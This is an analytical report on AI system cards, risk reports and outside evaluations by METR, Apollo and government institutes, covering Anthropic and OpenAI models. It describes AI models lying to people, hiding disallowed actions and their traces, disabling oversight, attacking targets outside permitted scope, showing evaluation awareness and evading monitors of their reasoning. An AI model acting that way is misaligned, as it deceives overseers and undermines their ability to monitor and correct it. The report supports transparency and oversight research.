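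Mythos Preview's reckless actions are easier to find than the abstract of its system card suggests. The abstract, on page 3, covers the model's capabilities, the card's contents and Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but doesn't mention misbehavior. However, the contents list on page 5 has a heading for "rare, highly-capable reckless actions", and Anthropic writes in the introduction that such actions can be very concerning.

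The abstract also leaves out some of the card's most important statements, which are on page 15. Anthropic wrote that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly disallowed actions, and even more rarely had seemed to hide them on purpose. It had also discovered oversights late in its evaluations, and it wasn't confident that it had found every problem of this kind. The company called it alarming that the world seemed on track to build superhuman systems quickly without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

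### Findings among the test results

People also describe findings in short documents as buried. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post from February 2026, uses the word for findings in both models' system cards. The author spent a weekend reading the two cards, which total 244 pages. Anthropic's accounts for about 210 of those pages, so OpenAI's has only about 30.

The main example from OpenAI comes from a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a weakness that the testers had left by mistake, removed signs that the system had detected it, and then completed its task. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The card is short, so the finding was probably easy to miss because of its placement rather than the card's length. OpenAI reported it among its cybersecurity results, where readers interested in the model's general behavior might not look.

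The post also describes a test in which Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. It earned significantly more than previous models, partly by lying, fixing prices and exploiting its business partners. In a table of benchmark results, its higher earnings would look like simple progress.

The example from Opus 4.5 was about halfway through that model's card. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) contrasts the card with the launch announcement, which included a much more flattering story from a customer service test. The airline in the test did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, but the model found a legitimate way around the rule by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The blogger wrote that marketing materials "only scratch the surface" and turned to the card for more detail.

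### From abstracts to executive summaries

Anthropic's older abstracts mostly listed the subjects a card covered. The only result in the Claude 4 abstract was the safety level Anthropic chose for each model. Anthropic still used this kind of abstract for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview abstract in April was only about 150 words long.

By the end of May, Anthropic had switched to an executive summary that gave its conclusions on each subject. Outsiders could use it on the day of the release. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), published that day, highlighted the training trend that Anthropic had called "most concerning" in the summary, and raised the question of what justifies a release when evaluation can't keep up with capability.

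The Fable 5 summary, in June, has roughly 850 words on two pages. It reports several results that reflect badly on the model or make it harder to assess:

- The model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic saw room for improvement in some areas of child safety.
- Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, but this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.
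- The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and readings of its internals indicated that it knew these actions were wrong.
- It showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, and did not always express this in words.
- Its written reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

Readers would learn much more about the model's faults from this summary alone than from the Mythos Preview abstract alone. Anthropic has kept using executive summaries, including in the September card for Fable 5.1. In the summary for Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

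A developer can list many regressions in a summary and still leave out the one an outside analyst would have put first. Besides the hidden safeguard, the Fable 5 summary leaves out the UK institute's finding of a sevenfold increase in compromised safety research tasks. It also describes the model as broadly comparable to its predecessors on prompt injection, where Simula noticed a decline, and highlights the best result so far on an outside benchmark.

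Mistakes in a summary also matter more, because fewer readers will check them against the rest of the card. The Fable 5 summary gave the alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the full assessment. In August, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anyone who had relied on the uncorrected summary could have thought nothing changed in August.

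### How long the cards take to read

The Mythos Preview card is about 482,000 characters long, or roughly 80,000 words at six characters per word, counting spaces. At 240 words a minute, it would take a little over five and a half hours to read.

The table applies the same speed to other documents. The estimate for Fable 5 assumes its card has as many words per page as the Mythos Preview card. The last row uses the word count from Campsie and colleagues' collection.

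| Text | Approximate words | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview abstract | 150 | Under a minute |
| Fable 5 executive summary | 850 | 3½ minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra card | 28,000 | 2 hours |
| Mythos Preview card | 80,000 | 5½ hours |
| Fable 5 card | 104,000 | 7 hours |
| 22 model and system cards | 476,000 | 33 hours |

These reading times are rough estimates. Readers will skip some of the text, such as the contents list and the blocked web addresses. But they need time to study the charts, which the character count leaves out, and most people read a technical account of a virology trial more slowly than a newspaper.

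A specialist would therefore need a long day to read one card. The four that Anthropic published from 7 April to 9 June 2026 would take about 24 hours, or three working days in nine weeks, at the same speed and density. Few journalists could spend that much time on one company's documents and still cover its competitors.

### Who reads them

Even the most committed readers review a card in parts. Mowshowitz spread his review of the Mythos Preview card over several posts. In the first, he left the capability results and staff impressions for later and skipped the cybersecurity section because he thought the card was the wrong place to learn what the model could do in that area.

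It is hard to tell how many others read the cards. Mowshowitz's remark about "20 people like me" was an offhand guess. The Hacker News discussion of the Fable 5 card had 168 points in one saved copy, but points are votes, which people can cast without opening the link.

A few readers seem to be enough to find and spread a dramatic result. The blackmail test and the hidden safeguard were easy to explain in a headline, so one person could find the passage and others would repeat it. A result such as the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research is harder to spot, because a reader has to understand the test and compare the model with earlier ones. It is also less likely to spread once found. How quickly outsiders found the five results in the first table may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they would find equally important technical ones.

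Readers can now also ask a chatbot to summarize a card. This saves hours, but a short summary of 317 pages could easily leave out a paragraph or two about a safeguard, as Anthropic's own summary did. Asking a specific question would probably work better, but only if the reader knows what to ask, and before 9 June few people would have thought to ask whether Anthropic sometimes made Fable 5's help worse on purpose without telling users.

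## Whether outside testing checks the developer's claims

In most cases, the developer runs and grades the tests reported in a system card and writes up the results, so readers have to decide whether to believe them. Outside testers can make a card more trustworthy, and some cards include their unwelcome findings, such as Apollo Research's advice against using an early version of Claude Opus 4. However, the developer decides what outside testers may see and often summarizes their findings. One of the most thorough outside checks of 2026 appeared in a separate report, four days before Anthropic published a card with a claim on the same subject.

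### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4 is best known for an episode in which the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had poor eyesight.

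The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie and get a person to believe it. As a single example, it doesn't show how often the model would do this. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 could carry out a long plan by itself, and the testers found overall that it could not. But OpenAI added that the launched version had improved in some of the abilities that had limited earlier versions, so the testers' reassuring finding applied to a weaker model than the one the public got.

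OpenAI's o1 card of December 2024 reported that the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases in a test by Apollo Research. Apollo had strongly urged o1 to pursue a goal above all else and led it to believe that it would be shut down for doing so. The rate is more useful than an anecdote, though it applies only to a situation that Apollo built to bring out such behavior. Apollo published its own paper the same month, so readers could compare OpenAI's summary with Apollo's account.

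Governments joined the outside testing in 2024. The British and American AI institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and later published a joint report. METR contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o card that year and tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Such answers can cover things that a tester can't measure, but they are still claims by the developer.

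The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 includes outside testing in its parts on AI research, cyberattacks, alignment and welfare. Going by the contents list, the outside testing takes up about 11 of the card's 245 pages. Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to outside groups, including government organizations, to test for cyber risks, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, has a section in the alignment assessment. Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist assessed the model's welfare.

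Some of these contributions check the developer's claims better than others. If a government institute breaks into a network with the model's help, its result can contradict the developer's finding on cyber risk. A psychiatrist's view of the model's personality is a weaker check, because it adds a second opinion on a question that nobody knows how to settle.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card's account of Eleos's findings in the summary of the welfare results and the section on Eleos's assessment, because it had not matched the most recent version of Eleos's report. The list of changes at the front doesn't give the old wording, so a reader needs both versions of the card to see what Anthropic changed. The mistake shows that a developer can introduce errors when it puts a tester's findings into its card.

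### What decides the value of an outside test

How well outside testing checks a developer's claims depends first on which version the outsiders tested. An early version may be weaker than the released model, as GPT-4's was, or stronger. Time matters too, because a tester with only a few days may not find the best way to draw out a model's abilities. Testers may get only an ordinary chat window, or they may also get the model's private reasoning, versions without safeguards, and access to staff who can explain how the company trained the model.

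Readers also need to know who chose the tests, since a developer could ask only about risks on which it expects to do well. They also need to know who wrote the published text and whether the tester may publish separately, because a tester who can do so can correct a misleading summary.

The table lists answers to these questions for three cases. METR began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, so all three involve essentially the same organization.

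| Question | GPT-4, 2023 | Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Anthropic's pace of research, August to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which version? | Early versions only | An early version | Data on released and unreleased models, with no hands-on use |
| How long? | Not stated in the card | A limited period in March | Eleven weeks |
| What access? | Use of the model, without further training | Use of the model on METR's tasks | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
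| Who chose the tests? | The testers | METR | METR, though Anthropic could decline requests |
| Who wrote the text? | OpenAI, in the card | METR, in its own publication | METR, with redactions by Anthropic |
| Could the testers publish separately? | Yes | Yes, and METR did in May | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions |

Both limited access and a shortage of long tasks constrained METR's test of Mythos Preview. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so harder tasks would have helped more than extra time with the model.

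METR got much deeper access in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This kind of statement is very useful in a card, because without it a reader can't tell whether a section is short because the tester found little or because the developer cut a lot.

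Money is another possible source of bias. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts model access and free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of a model (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with them. However, Anthropic gave METR broad access a few months after METR published a highly critical review, which is some evidence that the criticism didn't reduce its access.

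Evaluation awareness also affects outside testing, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could mislead an outside tester as easily as its developer. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both versions voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Company records of actual work by people and models are less affected by this problem, and METR relied on such records in its autumn assessment.

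### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

In November 2026, Anthropic and METR published figures within days of each other on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The size of the speedup helps determine whether the company has crossed the automated R&D threshold in its safety framework.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about risk in October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In this kind of review, the outside reviewer mainly checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

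In May 2026, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey on using the model. Earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. It kept these criticisms in an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

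That possibility became the main issue in August. In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

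METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known that Anthropic privately considered the result so close. METR's access helped reveal this, but its review came out on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report, and by then Anthropic had released several more models.

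On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied the whole company's progress, including three unreleased models that it called Models 2, 3 and 4, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

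The central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the models' scores but not for other choices in the analysis. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with different assumptions, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast.

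METR also used interviews and other evidence, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup.

Four days later Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card, which claims that use of the model did not double the pace of research and estimates recent progress at 1.88. That estimate and METR's 1.9 both use Anthropic's index and data, so neither independently confirms the other, and METR checked the analysis much more than the underlying scores.

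As Mowshowitz objected, the uncertainty is too large to rule out a doubling. But METR's estimate covers progress from all causes, while Anthropic's statement covers only the effect of using one model. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's statement is consistent with METR's central estimate.

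The released model was weaker at AI research than the early version METR had tested. Mowshowitz linked METR's estimate to Model 4, a later model than the one behind Mythos 5.2. He thought Anthropic might have deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below 2, but he gave no direct evidence.

The threshold also counts overall and expected progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also concluded that it had crossed the threshold in its share-offering document of 10 November, but wrote that it had not based this conclusion on its observations of current models. It also told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, and that this might happen again.

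The Mythos 5.2 card has its own section on METR's testing, but the conclusions Mowshowitz quotes from it don't address the claim about doubling. METR thought the early version was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. Full automation is the harder of the two ways to cross the threshold. METR based these conclusions partly on Anthropic's own reports, including that the model solved most of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. A reader who saw METR's name in the card could easily assume that METR had confirmed the doubling claim.

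Researchers without special access had questioned Anthropic's reasoning too. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised staff productivity about ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that speeding up people's work that much, about 40-fold, would much more than double progress.

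By October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that figure and METR's are both roughly right, progress doubled with a productivity gain much smaller than 40-fold, which fits Redwood's view better. But staff voted with emoji reactions, and people can feel far more productive than they are.

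### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

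Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

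This is a better reason for secrecy than most, because METR was studying the danger of faster AI progress, and publishing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research could help rivals speed up theirs. But the same details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. Letting a second independent group see the full evidence would reduce the reliance on METR without revealing anything to competitors.

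### What auditors ask for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for going further. Miles Brundage, who was OpenAI's head of policy research when it launched DALL·E 2, now works at AVERI, an organization that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work and more access if companies adopted the proposal.

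They argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust in AI companies, because many details are legitimately confidential and experts have to interpret them. Other industries deal with this by letting independent auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. An AI auditor would likewise examine training processes, governance records and the insides of models, and interview staff.

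Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. Its near-term goal for the leading developers is the second level, where auditors see more private information and look more broadly at the company. The top two levels are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

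Several of their other requirements would answer questions that current cards leave open:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the company, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting.
- Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor.
- Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.
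- Each finding would come with conditions for its validity and would lapse when they no longer held.

METR's autumn assessment meets some of these standards. METR controlled its methods, took no fee, interviewed staff and looked beyond a single model. Redaction wouldn't disqualify the assessment, since Brundage and colleagues accept shortened public versions if the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and the assessment covered only one subject, once.

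Studying that one subject at one company also took roughly 27 working weeks of staff time. Auditing weapons, cybersecurity and alignment in the same depth at every leading developer would take far more people than METR used here. Brundage and colleagues recognize the shortage and want the number of auditors to grow quickly, with an accreditation program and a body that can withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

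In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, the company committed to embedding third-party evaluators within it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate work that had begun well before then, but was also a good illustration of why such evaluators would be useful.

The main advantage of embedded evaluators should be speed. An evaluator working inside Anthropic in August could have objected to the public wording on the factor of 2 before the report came out, instead of twelve weeks later. Embedded evaluators would also see models that staff use internally for weeks or months before any card exists.

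Evaluators who work so closely with a company could become reluctant to criticize it, and they would depend on it for continued access. Readers would therefore need the same facts about them as about any outside tester, above all whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's permission. Without that right, evaluators could still warn managers about a problem, but readers of the card might never learn of the disagreement.

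## How system cards relate to blog posts, technical reports and risk reports

Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview in four main documents: a launch post, a technical post on cybersecurity, the system card and a report on alignment risk. Other developers also spread their findings over several documents, which they write for different readers and often publish on different dates.

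| Document | Purpose | Main readers | When it usually appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post | Announces the model and presents its strengths | Customers, journalists, the public | Release day |
| System card | Reports tests, safeguards and reasons for release | Researchers, critics, specialist journalists | Release day, sometimes later |
| Technical report | Explains how the developer built the model and how it scores | AI researchers and engineers | With the release, or later for a whole model family |
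| Risk report | Argues how large the risk from the developer's models is | Company leaders, outside reviewers, policy specialists | At intervals, covering several models |
| Framework report | Compares one model with the thresholds in the safety framework | Safety specialists, officials | With the release or soon after |
| Addendum | Adds a new version or product to an existing card | Readers of the original card | When the addition comes out |
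| Web hub | Collects or summarizes the other documents | Anyone looking for a particular card | Continually updated |

Google's separate report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro is a framework report, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a web hub.

The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) classifies documents by subject instead of length. It lists the evaluation report, which describes a particular test, alongside the model card and the system card. Test results may no longer apply once a company changes a product, for instance by adding web browsing to a chatbot, so an evaluation report should identify the exact version tested.

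System cards usually cover the model, the product and the tests together, and developers divide the rest of the material in different ways.

### Four arrangements

OpenAI attached GPT-4's card to the technical report in 2023, so the benchmark results and safety findings were in one file. It later published cards on their own, and it now extends some of them after release. The GPT-6 Astra card came out on 3 September 2026. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Adding appendices saves repetition, but someone looking for safety information on GPT-6 Sol has to know that it is at the end of the Astra card.

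OpenAI also publishes the opening section of the Astra card as a separate page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven things the company considers most important about the launch.

Google published a short model card and a long safety report together for Gemini 4 Argon. According to Mowshowitz, the card covers training data and hardware, intended uses, benchmark scores, refusals and the model's knowledge cutoff of March 2026. That is much of what a business needs to choose a model. In the card's summary of severe risks, Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds.

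The safety report gives more detail. Before mitigations, the model might be approaching the levels at which it could significantly help with major cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information or undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz also learned that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google wrote in the card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds.

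Anthropic publishes a full card for each major release and a risk report every few months. In later cards, it updates the risk report by stating what has changed.

### The risk report

Anthropic first tried this kind of document in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the models in use that summer might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described the report as practice for possible future duties and found the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

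For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic prepared a similar report but planned to publish it shortly after the launch, so readers of the card on release day didn't yet have the full argument about sabotage.

The first regular risk report, also from February, covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic put details of its internal monitoring and security in the appendices, along with a list of all Claude models. This information applies to the whole company, so it makes more sense to state it once than to repeat it in every card.

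The Mythos Preview card was the first to update a risk report. The table compares Anthropic's conclusions in that card with the ratings in the August risk report, as rud.is summarized them.

| Risk | Mythos Preview card, April | August risk report, compared with February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Raised from very low to low |
| Automated AI research | Threshold not crossed, but with less confidence than for any prior model | Still low, with less conviction |
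| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

The August report covers the period up to 15 July, a month before publication. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an executive summary followed by a discussion of each risk in turn. For each risk, Anthropic describes the relevant models, their behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining danger. It estimates the total risk and how much Anthropic adds to the risk that other developers already create. A later part covers the company's mistakes in training and monitoring, and the benefits it sees in operating as a frontier developer.

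Anthropic wrote the chapter on misalignment as a chain of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many later claims would fail if this one were false. This structure makes the chapter much like a safety case, and it let Mowshowitz respond claim by claim. He thought the first claim was probably true for now. But he rejected the claim that Anthropic's list of eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe was sufficient, because an advanced AI might do something that isn't on the list.

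The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. System cards usually come with a release, so a company that published only cards might never tell the public about a model like this. Mowshowitz was at first skeptical of regular risk reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much new information.

### Mythos Preview in four documents

Anthropic divided its claims about Mythos Preview among the four documents by subject. The card refers readers to the launch post for Anthropic's work with partners on securing software, and to the technical post for details of the model's cyber skills.

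| Document | Main claim | Support for it | What a reader of this document alone would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post | Selected partners should use the model to defend important software | Partners' statements | Most of the test evidence |
| Technical post | The model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities | An estimate from 198 reviewed reports, and detailed examples | That nearly all the Firefox successes relied on two bugs |
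| System card | Catastrophic risks remain low, and the model is the best-aligned so far | Tests, expert judgement and stated doubts | The number of vulnerabilities, and much of the argument about misalignment |
| Alignment risk update | The risk from misalignment is very low, but higher than before | A long argument, with some text removed | The findings on weapons |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It applies the answers to six ways the model could contribute to disaster, such as hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use. Anthropic presented the model's cyber skills to partners as useful for defense, but this report treats them as a risk because they also make the model better at getting around restrictions.

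The two documents present some of the same findings with different degrees of certainty. In the card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained by "essentially all available measures", but in the risk update it wrote more cautiously that the model "appears to be" the best-aligned it had released.

Anthropic was also more direct in the risk update about its own mistakes. One of the update's four core findings is that the company had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for this model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones. The card's introduction also mentions problems in the company's safety processes, but without details found in the risk update, such as the error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward software.

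Anthropic expressed more confidence on one point in the risk update than in the card. In the card, it wrote that it wasn't sure it had found every problem of the kind it described. In the risk update, as Redwood Research quotes it, it concluded that the model had no unknown propensities "that would increase alignment risk". Both statements can be true if any undiscovered problems are minor, but people who read only the card would get a different idea of how sure Anthropic was from people who read only the risk update.

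The "overall risk" in the update also covers only some of the model's risks. Anthropic left out deliberate misuse and the model's honest mistakes. It also left out every route to disaster that depends on use outside the company, because the model was not on general sale, although some partners were using it.

Anthropic changed the risk update on 10 April, two days after it corrected the card. One change clarified that its staff had attacked only one key component of the training monitoring system. Anyone who read the update in its first three days could have overestimated how thoroughly Anthropic had tested its monitoring. Both versions have 7 April on the cover, so readers need to look for the list of changes to tell them apart.

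### GPT-6 Astra and the "most aligned model"

OpenAI published a safety post shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra. In it, OpenAI promised that the system card would include the details of its tests. The launch post, the safety overview and the system card then came out on the same day.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the company's "most aligned model". The post's main evidence is a test that OpenAI built after its agents hacked the website Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task, with a tempting target outside the permitted area. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

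Much further down, one paragraph of the post reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, meaning that a person or program reading it is less likely to notice misbehavior. The safety overview lists this fifth of seven points, two places after the claim that Astra is better aligned.

The two claims don't contradict each other, because alignment concerns what a model does and monitorability concerns how well others can detect what it does. An honest employee who keeps poor records is still honest, but a manager will have a harder time confirming it.

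OpenAI justifies releasing Astra, which is harder to monitor, by pointing to its better alignment results, but at least one of those results depends on monitoring. In that test, OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

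Other evidence doesn't have this weakness. The test with the forbidden target measures what the model attacks, regardless of what it writes. Monitors that saw only the models' actions also did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but part of that improvement came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skillfully.

The outside tests in the card had more mixed results. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra attacked open-source software outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so these figures may not predict what it would do in real work. Apollo Research had three days for its tests and found frequent signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated. Apollo did not consider the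 low rates of misbehavior in its tests to be substantial evidence either way.

Neither outside result appears in the launch post's alignment section or in the safety overview. Together, the tests support the claim that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in many situations. "Most aligned model" is a broader claim, and a reader of the launch post would learn little about the doubts surrounding it.

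OpenAI also described the monitoring problem less fully in the launch post than in the card. It wrote in the post that the finding came from tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring, but reported in the card that monitorability had also fallen without such a request, mostly because Astra wrote less. Astra had also gained much more control over its reasoning. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about what to write in it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra had to think about anything except the question. It described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

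eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treated the safety disclosures as more consequential than the gains OpenAI highlighted at launch, so the finding did reach some people who would never open the card.

### What splitting gains and costs

Separate documents let each reader start with something short. A customer can read Google's model card, and a biosecurity specialist can read the safety report. Reviewers can also examine one argument at a time. METR reviewed only the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

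Once several documents cover the same material, however, a developer has to keep them consistent. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the health scores in Astra's system card because it had set up the tests wrongly. The card now gives 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, while the launch post gives 63.4. The difference is small, but someone who reads only the post won't know about the correction.

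The safety overview has a similar problem. It appears both in the card and on a separate OpenAI page, but only the card's version of the point on alignment directs readers to the limitations of OpenAI's tests, including evaluation awareness. OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limitations on 9 September, six days after the launch, when most of the news coverage had probably already appeared.

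Reviews can also go out of date. METR wrote two reviews of the February report and recommended the original review, which assessed the text METR first received. A reader following the dispute now needs both versions of the review and has to know which version of Anthropic's report each one covers.

A risk report may not cover every subject or period. The August report does not list cyberattacks among the main threats, which Mowshowitz found odd, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. The most capable model discussed in the February report was Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview that month, six weeks before the public got any assessment of its risks.

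The AI Research Center accepts that a single long document may be easier to publish and navigate, and that separate documents cause duplication and confusion. It recommends keeping the parts distinct even within one document, and giving each a date, an exact model version and a history of changes. It also recommends that when one part changes, the developer show which others need review.

It also asks developers to distinguish between results they are withholding and tests they never ran. Anthropic does some of this in the alignment risk update, where footnotes mark where it removed text. The Astra card has a dated list of changes at the top, but a customer who reads only the launch post won't see it.

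## Whether longer cards disclose more of what outsiders need

Longer cards seem to include more of what outsiders need to know about a model's risks and safeguards, but not about the data and computing power used to train it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who check companies' documents against a list of questions. Their samples include only a few models with long cards, so any comparison between length and disclosure is rough.

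### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies' transparency since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt for many products. A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each question it answers well enough. The questions cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself and its use after release. Points can come from any public document, not just the system card.

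| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports and could add new information |
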